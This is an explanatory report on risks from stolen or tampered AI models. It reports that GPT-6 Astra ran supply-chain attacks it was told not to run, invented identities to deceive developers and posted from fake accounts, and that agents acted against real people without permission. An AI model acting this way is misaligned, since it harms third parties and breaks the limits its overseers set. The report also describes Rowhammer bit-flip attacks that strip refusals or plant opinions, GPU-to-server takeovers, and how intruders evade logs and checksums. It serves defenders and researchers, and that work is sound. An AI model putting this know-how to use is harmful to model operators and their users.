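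AISI's September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra took place in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. The model completed a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) explains that these attacks were outside the scope of the task. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. The percentages therefore show how often a model attacked without being asked, not how often it would succeed if a thief asked it to attack. AISI also cautions that the models may have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation.

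A July 2026 test by AISI suggests that an attacker might lose control of a stolen model. AISI was testing agents with classifiers turned off and access to the internet when its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Agents had been acting against real people and organisations without permission. AISI staff began reviewing the activity within minutes, but a criminal may have nobody watching a stolen model and may not care what it does.

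### Biological weapons

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended biology questions in 2024 and exceeded it by up to 60% by late 2025. They also outperformed PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, which had been gpt-oss's weak point on different tests.

In June 2026, Anthropic judged in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that a stronger model, Mythos 5, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" when used without safeguards, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

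The best experimental evidence on beginners is less alarming. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 people, some of whom could use AI models while the rest had only the internet. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about the same size, that is four people against five. These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate benefit or hindrance from the models, which dated from mid-2025.

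These findings are compatible because Anthropic was judging what a newer model could do for people who already have money, staff and equipment, while the trial tested whether older models could make up for a lack of laboratory experience. This implies that a stolen model is more useful to a state programme or a well-funded group than to a lone amateur. The conclusion about amateurs is less certain, because nobody has published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

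Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is one safeguard that could in principle survive theft of the model, but the evidence that it works is mixed. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training, and Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering worked well for open-weight protein models, but that the effect might not last after further training.

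### Persuasion

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

Removing the safeguards may not add much here. Writing a persuasive message is an ordinary use of a chatbot, and a request to argue for a candidate looks much the same whether it comes from a campaign volunteer or a foreign intelligence service. The provider's account checks and monitoring probably matter more than the model's refusals, because they can reveal that one customer is running thousands of false personas. A thief with his own copy of the model avoids that scrutiny but still has to find an audience, whereas an attacker who secretly changes a popular chatbot's instructions already has one.

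### From capability to harm

An attacker who steals a dangerous model still needs hardware to run it. The 1.05-terabyte model from the discussion of bandwidth limits would need at least 14 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold its weights, or 16 to leave some working room. If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, 16 cost $48 an hour, and a run as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy costs about $740. That is several times what AISI's runs cost, because a provider shares its machines among many customers, but a criminal group could pay it. Computing power becomes a serious obstacle only if the attacker wants hundreds or thousands of agents working at once.

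Lack of skill is less of an obstacle to hacking than it was in 2025, when gpt-oss couldn't complete an attack on a simple simulated network. An attacker still has to get the stolen model running, find a first way into the target, and avoid or outpace any security team, as AISI points out in a passage Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. None of the ranges shows that a model can do this against alert defenders.

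A biological attack also requires materials, equipment and people who can do the work without hurting themselves or attracting attention. A model can give advice, but it can't supply any of these. Hacking needs almost nothing physical, and poorly defended targets are plentiful. An attacker with a stolen model could therefore do serious harm most easily through cyberattacks, even if the worst biological attack would kill far more people.

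### What theft adds when open models are close behind

If a free model can do nearly the same things, a thief gains only a head start. Epoch AI estimates the head start by asking how long ago closed models reached the score that the best open model has now. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored more than that in November 2025, five months earlier. Estimates vary with the period and the skill:

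| What was compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking, open models of January to September 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

The theft uses up part of the lead. Suppose a thief starts copying a model on the day of its release, and a limit on outgoing bandwidth makes the copying take 97 days. With a lead of four months, or about 122 days, he has 25 days left before an open model catches up. With a lead of six and a half months, the figure for hacking, he has about 100.

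By this argument, theft adds fairly little, and policymakers should perhaps worry more about open releases. But the months before open models catch up may matter most. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. Theft takes that time away, and it gives the attacker an unrestricted model while many defenders use a version that refuses some of their requests. By contrast, an open release is available to defenders as well as attackers, and Hugging Face used one to investigate the July 2026 intrusion.

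An average also hides sudden jumps. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy but its successor always did, so a thief who took the newer model would have gained an ability the older one lacked. AISI warns that its measured lag doesn't predict whether open models will match the recent jumps in hacking ability. Kimi K3 hadn't matched them by July 2026 and trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at building exploits. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason, since it can fail to pass on some of the original model's abilities.

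The lag is also measured from a closed model's release, but the most attractive target may be a model the developer hasn't released. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months, a thief who copies it at the start of that period gains those three months as well. The thief's lead would also grow if developers of capable open models began to keep their weights private, as Z.ai briefly did.

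The value of a head start depends on the attack. Exploits become less useful as people install updates, so a hacker with 25 days of unique access can do a lot of damage. A biological attack would probably take many months to prepare, and a group without a laboratory could begin the work and wait for an open model to catch up. A few months' lead is therefore a stronger reason to protect weights against hackers than against people trying to make biological weapons, unless open models stop catching up.

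## Changing a running model by flipping bits in memory

An attacker may want to alter a model while other people are using it, by changing some of its weights in the memory of the machine that runs it. Normally he would need permission to write to that memory, but Rowhammer, the memory fault mentioned earlier, can let him change the weights without it.

Ordinary computer memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. When a program reads the same row over and over, charge leaks in the rows beside it. The chip recharges every row many times a second, but if enough charge leaks between recharges, a bit flips from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. A program can therefore corrupt someone else's data by reading its own. Newer memory is often easier to disturb. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which an older type of chip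 (DDR3) needed 139,000 accesses before a bit flipped, while a later low-power type needed 4,800.

### Why one bit can matter

One wrong bit among a language model's billions of weights is usually harmless. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials on a small language model, each of which flipped about 3 in every 10,000 bits at random. Most trials left the model close to normal, but in 26 of them (5.2%) it became far worse at predicting text. The paper also identifies single bits that could cause this kind of failure on their own.

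The damage depends largely on what the bit stands for. Many language models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number (FP16), which works like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, five give the exponent and ten give the mantissa, which holds the digits. If e is the number stored in the exponent bits and m the number in the mantissa bits, the size of the weight is normally (1 + m/1024) × 2<sup>e−15</sup>. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PRISONBREAK*, give the example of a weight of about −0.11:

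| | Sign | Exponent | Mantissa | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 1 | 01011 | 1100000000 | −1.75 × 2<sup>−4</sup>, about −0.11 |
| One mantissa bit flipped | 1 | 01011 | 1110000000 | −1.875 × 2<sup>−4</sup>, about −0.12 |
| Top exponent bit flipped | 1 | 11011 | 1100000000 | −1.75 × 2<sup>12</sup>, or −7,168 |

The top exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536. This bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, a range that includes most weights in a neural network. An attacker who flips it in one of those weights can put a very large number into a calculation that normally uses small ones.

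### From broken image models to missing refusals

Researchers had known about Rowhammer in ordinary computer memory for over a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, at the University of Toronto, first demonstrated it on a separate graphics card. They used an Nvidia A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud companies also rent out. They found eight bits they could flip in the four sections of memory they tested.

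They then tried four of those flips on five well-known image-recognition models. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight, and each cut accuracy from 57–80%, depending on the model, to 0.02–0.12%. Random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories would score 0.1%. The other two flips hit mantissa bits and had almost no effect. The low scores are the worst of 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, but eight attempts were enough on average.

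The same methods produced no flips on two other Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080, and Lin and colleagues could not determine why. The memory in those GPUs may be harder to disturb or better defended, and the A100's may correct single-bit errors before they can be detected. Individual chips also differ, so testing one card of each type gives only weak evidence about other A100s and RTX 3080s.

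Coalson and colleagues set out to make a language model stop refusing harmful requests while otherwise working normally. This is harder than making a model get nearly every picture wrong. A model that broken is useless, and its operator would probably notice quickly. They first posted their results in December 2024, and a later version adds an attack on real hardware.

Most of the experiments simulated the attack by changing the bits in software. After 5 to 25 flips, ten open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters complied with 80–98% of the harmful requests in a standard test. Their accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by about 2 percentage points on average. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 complied with 1.3% of the harmful requests before any flips, 63% after ten, and 87% after 25.

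The team ran the hardware test on an A6000 GPU and found ten bits in its memory that they could flip. Only two were in useful positions, so they reused those two for different weights. With 19 to 25 flips, five models complied with 69–91% of the harmful requests, and ordinary accuracy fell by about 3 points. The change affects everyone who uses that copy of the model until the operator reloads it, and it requires no special prompt.

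These success rates come from an automatic judge, which sometimes counts repetitive nonsense as a harmful answer. Coalson and colleagues saw this mainly with an older attack they ran for comparison, and they report that their own altered models gave coherent answers. They also measured an internal signal that normally precedes a refusal. Other ways of removing refusals weaken this signal, but after the bit flips it stayed nearly as strong as before. A monitor that only checks whether the signal is present might therefore miss the attack.

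### Smaller number formats

Many companies quantise their models, storing each weight in fewer than 16 bits to save memory and time. An 8-bit integer format (INT8) stores a whole number from −128 to 127, with no exponent, and a scale converts that number back into a weight. If the scale is 0.01, a stored 5 means 0.05. Flipping its top bit gives −123, or −1.23. That's a big change for one weight, but no flip can push it beyond −1.28 or 1.27.

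Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025), in *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, tested how much this helps, using simulated flips on three models. With up to 25 changes, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on FP16 models, less than 50% on INT8 models and less than 20% on models in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The most common form of FP8 has only four exponent bits, so flipping the top one multiplies a weight by 256 instead of 65,536, as in FP16. That may be part of the reason the attack succeeded least often on FP8 models.

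The protection is partial. With up to 150 flips, the attack's success rate stayed below 65% on FP8 models but was much higher on INT8 models and models with 4-bit integers (INT4). Quantising an already altered model doesn't reliably undo the change either. Converting models jailbroken in FP16 to 8 bits changed the jailbreak's success rate by less than 5%, while converting them to INT4 reduced it by 35% on average. A company that downloads a tampered 16-bit model and compresses it to 8 bits would probably keep the tampering.

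### False answers and shifted opinions

The attacks in studies from 2026 make subtler changes. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) made models give a chosen false answer to a chosen question with fewer than 50 bit flips. In their example, the altered model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States but still answers unrelated questions correctly. They tested Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models on reading, arithmetic and trivia questions, and report little or no loss of accuracy on other questions.

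Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits*, tried to change a model's opinions. A small number of flips made a shopping assistant consistently praise Coca-Cola and criticise Pepsi. In another example, the model went from supporting the scientific consensus on climate change to questioning it. The shift held when the researchers reworded the question, and other subjects were largely unaffected. This is closer to covert influence than anything in the earlier studies, because each answer can look like an ordinary judgement and a general accuracy test is unlikely to include the one subject that changed.

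*Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends these attacks to agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes flips that make some models generate text endlessly, which would waste the operator's computing power. Flips chosen for one model may also damage other models built on it. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) reports that, in the cases tested, flipping bits chosen on a language model cut accuracy by at least half in image-reading models built on it.

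*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that flipping a single bit in a popular type of model file made a model tell users that humans should be exterminated. The paper describes the attack as remote, but the attacker must first run a program on the victim's computer. The flips it classed as producing harmful output also reduced average accuracy to about 5%, compared with 57% after random flips. A model in that state has mostly stopped working, so it would be a poor tool for hidden manipulation.

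The studies differ in whether anyone flipped the bits in a real memory chip:

| Study | What changed | Flips | How the bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, *GPUHammer* | Accuracy of image models | 1 | Rowhammer on an A6000 |
| Coalson and colleagues, ten models | Refusals | 5–25 | Simulation |
| Coalson and colleagues, five models | Refusals | 19–25 | Rowhammer on an A6000 |
| Zahran and colleagues | Refusals in different number formats | Up to 150 | Simulation |
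| Guo and colleagues | Answers to chosen questions | Under 50 | Rowhammer assumed |
| Yan and colleagues, *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* | Opinions on chosen subjects | A small number | Rowhammer assumed |
| Yan and colleagues, *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* | Accuracy, reasoning and refusals | 1 | Rowhammer claimed |

A simulation can show that a model has weak points, but it is little evidence that an attacker could reach them, because only certain bits on a real chip will flip, and often in only one direction. Coalson and colleagues' hardware test is the best evidence here that a targeted attack can work despite these limits. An attacker who can remove a model's refusals on a real GPU could plausibly also plant a particular opinion in it, but that remains an inference.

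### What the attacker needs

Most of these attacks assume that the attacker knows the model's weights, shares a GPU with the victim and finds error correction switched off.

An attacker can easily meet the first condition for open models, because anyone can download the weights and work out in advance which bits matter. For closed models, it is a serious obstacle. Coalson and colleagues took bit flips chosen for one model and tested them on others whose weights the attacker had not seen. The success rate was 70% when the two models differed only in their last stage of training, but 16% when they differed in size and architecture.

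*Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that requires even less knowledge of the target. The attacker knows only the model's architecture and uses a public model of the same design to choose which bits to flip. The researchers tested the attack on six open models, mainly to degrade a model or force a particular classification. It could threaten a hospital that has privately adapted a public model, but it is less useful against a company that also keeps its architecture secret.

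Sharing a GPU usually means time-slicing, in which different customers' programs take turns on one card while their data stays in its memory. Cloud platforms support this, and it saves money. Sharing is less likely for the largest models, which fill several GPUs, so their operators have little reason to share them with other customers. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar also point out that two existing Nvidia features block their attack between customers. One gives each customer a separate part of the memory, and the other, for confidential computing, reserves whole GPUs for a single customer.

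The third condition was common, at least until recently. *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with error correction off by default. Error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits to the data. The A6000 appears to store one byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data, enough to repair one wrong bit and detect two. If three bits are wrong, ECC can "repair" the data incorrectly without any warning.

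ECC, which Nvidia had recommended as the main defence, stopped the first GPU attacks. In August 2026 the Toronto group published a much stronger attack in *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). With ECC off, it caused between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four types of workstation GPU, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. At that rate, several flips sometimes land in the same 16 bytes. The researchers counted 387 double flips and two triple flips in the memory they tested. With ECC on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error on an A6000 about once an hour, and each error made the card unusable until it was reset.

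ECC still makes it much harder to alter a model undetected. It corrects single flips and turns double flips into crashes, which an operator will notice. Only the rare triple flip goes undetected, and it would also have to hit a useful weight. The greater danger is that an attacker could use such errors to take over the whole machine, as the researchers did, and then rewrite any weight without having to target individual bits.

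GPUThor caused no flips in the tested GPUs that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type in the server GPUs that usually run the largest models. This is reassuring but may not last, because researchers have already used special test equipment to flip bits in an older version of HBM outside a GPU. So far, the hardware results cover only small and medium-sized models on workstation cards, and none of these studies has shown the same attack on a frontier model running on the machines that serve it.

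### Who would gain

An attacker who only wants dangerous answers has little reason to flip bits in memory. If the model is open, he can fine-tune his own copy without sharing a GPU with anyone or hoping for faulty memory. If the model is closed and he knows its weights, he has already stolen it and can fine-tune the stolen copy.

The attack makes more sense against people who rely on a model that somebody else runs. Suppose an investment firm uses an open model on rented GPUs to summarise news about companies. A rival who made the summaries slightly too favourable to one company could profit for weeks, whereas breaking the model would only inconvenience the firm for a day. Someone with a grudge against a provider might remove its chatbot's refusals to cause a scandal.

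Unlike most other ways of tampering, bit flips leave the model's file on disk unchanged, so comparing it with the developer's published version won't reveal them. Reloading the model restores the correct weights and erases most of the evidence, so an investigator who arrives after a restart may find only complaints from users.

The same property limits the attacker, who has to start again after every restart. A large service also runs many copies of a model, so he reaches only the users whose requests go to the altered copy. Anyone who has an employee's password can probably do more by editing the system prompt or replacing the file. Rowhammer suits an attacker who has no such access but can rent time on the right card. For now, the attack probably takes a skilled team, because it requires understanding both the model and the memory. Published attack code will reduce the skill required. The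 Toronto group has released its code for GPUHammer, and The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the group set 15 November 2026 as the release date for GPUThor's code.

### Defences and what they cost

ECC is the easiest place to start, since on many cards it needs only a change of setting. It takes up about 6% of the memory, and Lin, Qu and Saileshwar measured a slowdown of 3–10% in machine-learning programs. A provider that rents out thousands of GPUs would notice that loss, which helps explain why some left ECC off. Customers can't always turn it on themselves. The Toronto group rented three of its four types of card from a cloud provider that didn't offer the option.

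After GPUThor, Nvidia changed its advice. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, summarises the new guidance as leaving ECC on but not treating it as a complete defence, and reviewing who shares each GPU. Giving every customer a separate card removes an attacker's access to other customers' weights, but it also loses the saving from sharing.

Operators can also watch for the attack by monitoring corrected memory errors, which Nvidia's software already counts. A sudden rise is a warning sign. But the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and if ECC miscorrects a triple bit flip, the alarm for uncorrectable errors doesn't go off. An attacker with ordinary user access can also read the counter to track the attack's progress.

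Some defences work on the model instead of the memory. Coalson and colleagues tried resetting any weight that moved outside its original range, which catches the enormous values that a flipped exponent bit can produce. This cut the attack's average success rate on three models from 87% to 10%, but an attacker who knew about the defence and chose smaller changes raised it to 70%. They also tested two defences designed against ordinary jailbreaks, and an attacker who planned for them still succeeded at least 86% of the time on average.

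An integrity check avoids this contest because it tests for any change to the weights. The operator calculates a checksum, a short number that depends on every weight, when the model is loaded and then recalculates it at intervals. An 8-billion-parameter model in FP16 takes up 16 gigabytes. An A6000 can read about 768 gigabytes a second, so it can read all the weights in about 0.02 seconds, not counting the time to calculate the checksum. Reading them once a minute would use roughly 0.03% of the card's time.

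Checking every minute could be frequent enough to stop the slower attacks. GPUHammer's 50 attempts took half an hour, or 36 seconds each. If every flip takes about that long, the 19 to 25 flips in Coalson and colleagues' hardware test would take 11 to 15 minutes, and the checks would find the first one or two flips long before the model stopped refusing. An attack that needs only one flip could still do harm until the next check.

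The underlying fault is in the chip, and no software update can remove it. *GPUThor* (Lin et al.) recommends stronger error correction and memory that counts how often a program accesses each row, but owners of existing cards would have to replace them to get either. Until then, a checksum of the weights is a sensible addition to ECC if the attacker can't reach the program that checks it. An attacker who controls the server can change the weights and make the program report no change.

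## Taking over the server through its graphics processor

In April 2026, three research groups disclosed attacks that use Rowhammer on a GPU to gain full or nearly full control of the server (The Hacker News, 2026). The University of Toronto group behind GPUHammer called its attack GPUBreach. Two other teams, based mainly at American universities, developed GDDRHammer and GeForge. All three attacks start from an ordinary user account that can run programs on the GPU.

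### Page tables and the IOMMU

Each program on a GPU uses its own memory addresses, which a page table translates into physical locations, one block (or "page") at a time. The table also keeps programs apart, because a program can read only the pages that its table's entries point to. Nvidia's GPUs store page tables in the same memory as programs' data, so Rowhammer can corrupt them too.

Suppose an entry sends a program to page 5, which is 0101 in binary. If the first bit flips, the entry becomes 1101 and sends the program to page 13. This usually doesn't help an attacker, since page 13 may be empty. But if page 13 holds part of the attacker's own page table, his program can now edit the table and give itself access to every page in the GPU's memory without any more bit flips.

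A GPU also copies data to and from the server's main memory, so its page-table entries can point there too. The input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) is hardware that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. If the IOMMU is off, someone who controls the GPU's page tables can read and write all of main memory, including the operating system and the data of the CPU's programs. If it is on, the GPU can reach only the areas that its driver shares with it.

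GPUBreach gets past the IOMMU by misusing those shared areas, where the GPU leaves messages for the driver. The driver runs with the operating system's full rights, and the Toronto researchers found dozens of places where it used values from the GPU without checking them. With a forged message, they made the driver overwrite memory that the GPU couldn't reach, which gave them administrator ("root") control of the machine. The IOMMU worked as designed, but it only limits where a GPU can write and doesn't check the content.

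### How the three attacks compare

The teams tested different cards and counted bit flips in different ways. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) reports the largest survey, and *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) extends the attack to the RTX 3060, a common desktop card.

| | GPUBreach | GDDRHammer | GeForge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards tested for bit flips | One RTX A6000 | 17 RTX A6000 and 8 RTX 6000 Ada | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 |
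| Flips found | 34 in six memory banks | 379 in four banks of one A6000 | Over 1,100 on the RTX 3060 |
| IOMMU during the attack | On | Off | Off |
| Furthest result shown | Root control of the server | Reading and writing all main memory | Root control of the server |

An A6000 has 384 memory banks, so the Toronto group searched less than 2% of its card. A press report quoted in Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) gives GeForge's totals as 202 bit flips on the A6000 and 1,171 on the RTX 3060. Lin and colleagues list 2.2 flips per bank on the A6000 for GeForge, 5.6 for GPUBreach and about 95 for GDDRHammer.

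Accounts of GDDRHammer also differ on whether it gives root control. It doesn't, according to *"GPUBreach": System takeover with bit flips in Nvidia GPU*, an article on the German technology site Heise. *GPU Memory Exploits*, the website of the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams, describes both attacks as a complete compromise of the machine. The disagreement is mostly about what the researchers demonstrated. Hu and colleagues only read and changed another program's secret, but an attacker who can write anywhere in main memory can also give himself root rights.

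The first GPU Rowhammer study had found bit flips on only one card. Hu and colleagues produced them on 16 of their 17 A6000s, so the weakness is common to that model. The number ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte. None of the eight newer Ada cards, which use a different type of memory, had any flips.

Most bit flips are useless for a takeover because they hit the wrong part of a page-table entry. Hu and colleagues could use 9.2% of theirs. Their cards averaged 4.65 flips an hour, or about one usable flip every 2.3 hours. On the most resistant of the 16 cards, it was about one every nine hours. The takeover then took 63 seconds on average. The Toronto group found nine usable flips in about 21 hours of searching six memory banks. It could then gain control of the GPU's memory in under 20 seconds.

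The weak bits differ from card to card, so an attacker has to do the slow work of finding them on the card he means to attack. That is easy on a shared office workstation. In a cloud that moves customers between machines, he might lose access to the card before he could use what he had learned.

### Keys, weights and code

Once they controlled the GPU's memory, the Toronto researchers tried to steal encryption keys from another program on the same card. The program used an Nvidia library for encryption that should withstand future quantum computers. Each private key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, but *GPUBreach* reports that the researchers recovered it in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges, or 4.4%. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who keeps trying for 100 exchanges has about a 99% chance of getting at least one key (1 − 0.956<sup>100</sup>), although a key from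 one exchange may unlock only one conversation.

A language model's weights are much easier to capture because they stay in memory for as long as the model is running. The researchers copied models of about 7 billion parameters, each roughly 16 gigabytes, in about a minute and a half. They used the copies only to identify each model's family (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral or Gemma). An attacker could probably rebuild a working model from such a copy, since it contains all the weights and he would only have to work out how they fit together.

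Encrypting the weights on disk doesn't prevent this, because an ordinary GPU has to hold them unencrypted to use them. Limiting outgoing bandwidth would help little with a model this small, since even a 1-megabit-per-second connection could transfer 16 gigabytes in about a day and a half.

The group also changed a single instruction in the GPU's copy of cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for the matrix arithmetic that neural networks depend on. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, and their running time changed by less than 7%. The weights were still correct, so a checksum of them would not have detected the change. An operator would also have to check the code in GPU memory, which ordinary users can't see.

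The paper's reviewers thought its more important contributions were the route to the GPU's page tables and the flaw in the driver. They were not very impressed by the key theft or the sabotage, since anyone who can read and write all of a GPU's memory can obviously do both.

### What control of the server adds

Someone who controls the GPU already has the model running on it. With root control of the server, an attacker can also read what passes through main memory, including users' questions and the answers. Many companies put each customer's programs in a container, which keeps them separate from other customers' programs but shares the server's operating system. An attacker who takes over that operating system can get into every container on the machine.

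The intruder can also interfere with monitoring. He controls the logs, the counts of memory errors, the program that calculates the checksum and any classifiers that screen requests, if they are on that server. To use the model for hacking, he could send it requests directly and delete the record. Logs already sent to another machine are safer, and equipment elsewhere on the network could still detect unusual traffic.

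Reloading the model undoes bit flips and other changes to its weights in memory, but an intruder with root control could install a program that makes the same changes again after every restart. This persistence would suit covert influence, which takes time to work.

From there the attacker may be able to reach other machines, though none of the three teams tested this step. Servers often store passwords and access keys for databases, file stores and the software that manages a whole cluster, and how far he gets depends on what these give him access to. A developer that gives every server access to all its models would lose much more than one that gives each server only the access it needs.

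After an attacker uses GPUBreach to gain root access, the GPU stops working properly and needs a reset. An operator might recognize this as a sign of an attack, or might treat it as an ordinary hardware fault and restart the card.

### Responses from Nvidia and the cloud companies

The Toronto group reported GPUBreach to Nvidia on 11 November 2025 and then to Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. Google paid a bounty of $600. Heise notes that Google sometimes pays $43,000 for serious flaws in its Chrome browser, and infers that Google saw little danger in GPUBreach. But the bounty may have been small because the faults are in Nvidia's cards and driver, not in a Google product.

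Nvidia replied that it might update its notice on Rowhammer. That notice dates from July 2025 and suggests turning on ECC, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*. Nvidia gave the GDDRHammer team the same advice.

The advice did not hold for long. On 29 April 2026, the Toronto group told Nvidia about GPUThor. Lin and colleagues found that when ECC detects a double error, the A6000 takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the program that encountered it. During that time, the attacker's program can still use the corrupted data.

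Changes to Nvidia's driver could block the takeover without fixing Rowhammer itself, so owners wouldn't have to replace their cards. The Toronto group recommends that the driver check everything it receives from the GPU, which would close the route past the IOMMU. To make the first step of the attack harder, the driver could also store page tables well away from users' data or in places an attacker can't predict. The group found that its takeover method worked on driver versions from 545 to 580.

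The GDDRHammer and GeForge teams say their attacks do not currently affect Nvidia's A100 and H100 data-centre GPUs. These GPUs use high-bandwidth memory with error correction built into the memory chips, which probably hides single bit flips. The teams warn that future attacks that flip several bits at once may get past this error correction.

The flaw in the driver, however, doesn't depend on the type of memory. The Toronto group repeated GPUBreach's attack on the driver with an L4 server card and a laptop GPU, simulating the bit flips because it couldn't produce real ones on either. An attacker who found another way to control a data-centre GPU's memory could use an unpatched driver to take over the server too.

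### Where the attacks would work

Unlike most of the attacks on weights in the previous section, these attacks don't require the victim to share a GPU. An attacker who tricks an engineer into running a malicious program on her workstation could use GPUBreach to go from her limited account to root. Small AI companies and university laboratories often develop models on such machines. A shared server is a better target because it holds other people's data.

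The attacks are less useful to a cloud customer who has a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) and a whole GPU to himself. The Nvidia driver normally runs inside that virtual machine, where he is already the administrator, so he gains nothing by taking it over. Cloud companies also need the IOMMU to connect a GPU to a virtual machine in this way, which rules out GDDRHammer and GeForge as published. GPUBreach concentrates on GPUs attached directly to a server or shared between containers.

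The laboratory conditions also made the attacks easier. The Toronto group turned ECC off, relied on a memory feature that some cloud set-ups disable, and assumed that the attacker could find out by other means where the core of the operating system sits in memory. It produced real bit flips on only one card. Hu and colleagues had the victim program print the address of its secret to verify the result, whereas a real attacker would have to search for that address. These simplifications are normal in this type of research, and a well-funded team could probably work around most of them, but the results still fall short of a takeover of a frontier developer's servers.

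### Two simpler routes to the same server

An attacker may also be able to take over a server without a memory fault, through its baseboard management controller. Many servers contain this small separate computer, which lets administrators restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in MegaRAC, management software that AMI supplies to many server makers. The flaw lets anyone who can reach the controller over the network bypass its login. It has the maximum severity score of 10, and in June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

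The other example is a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, which lets programs in containers use a GPU. In July 2025 the security company Wiz described how a malicious container could use the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, to gain root control of the server. The flaw was rated 9 out of 10 for severity, and Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments were vulnerable. Wiz demonstrated the attack but did not report any criminals using it.

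Either flaw would give an attacker roughly what GPUBreach does, without a day's search for weak bits and regardless of the GPU's memory. The flaw in the management controller is more worrying because attackers have already exploited it and the controller keeps working when the operating system is off. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping these controllers on a separate network that customers can't reach. Updates fix both flaws, and for a company with unpatched servers, installing them is more urgent than replacing cards that are vulnerable to Rowhammer.

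## Physical attacks on encrypted AI computing

An intruder with root control of a server can normally read everything in its memory, including the weights of any model running there. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts part of the memory and blocks all other access to it, including by the operating system, the administrator and the owner of the building. Engineers call this protected area a trusted execution environment (TEE).

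Encrypting an AI model's weights on disk doesn't protect them while the model is running, so a developer that wants to run its model on someone else's machine without trusting the owner also needs a way to protect the weights during use. Mathematicians have found ways to compute on data that stays encrypted, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), these aren't yet practical for AI models.

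### How a rented server gets the key

Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a rented server. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. It keeps the decryption key on a separate computer, the keyserver.
2. When the rented server starts, its hardware measures the software, which means calculating a hash, a type of checksum.
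3. The software in the protected area creates a fresh public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only this software can read. The hardware puts the public key and the hash into a statement and signs it with a secret key of its own. The signed statement is an attestation.
4. The keyserver checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the hash matches the approved software. If both are right, it encrypts the weights' key with the fresh public key and sends it to the server.
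5. The software in the protected area opens the message, decrypts the weights there and runs the model.

The design should expose only encrypted data, even to an attacker who controls everything outside the protected area, including the rest of the server and the storage. But the keyserver can't inspect the machine directly, so its decision in step 4 depends entirely on the attestation.

### Anthropic's design

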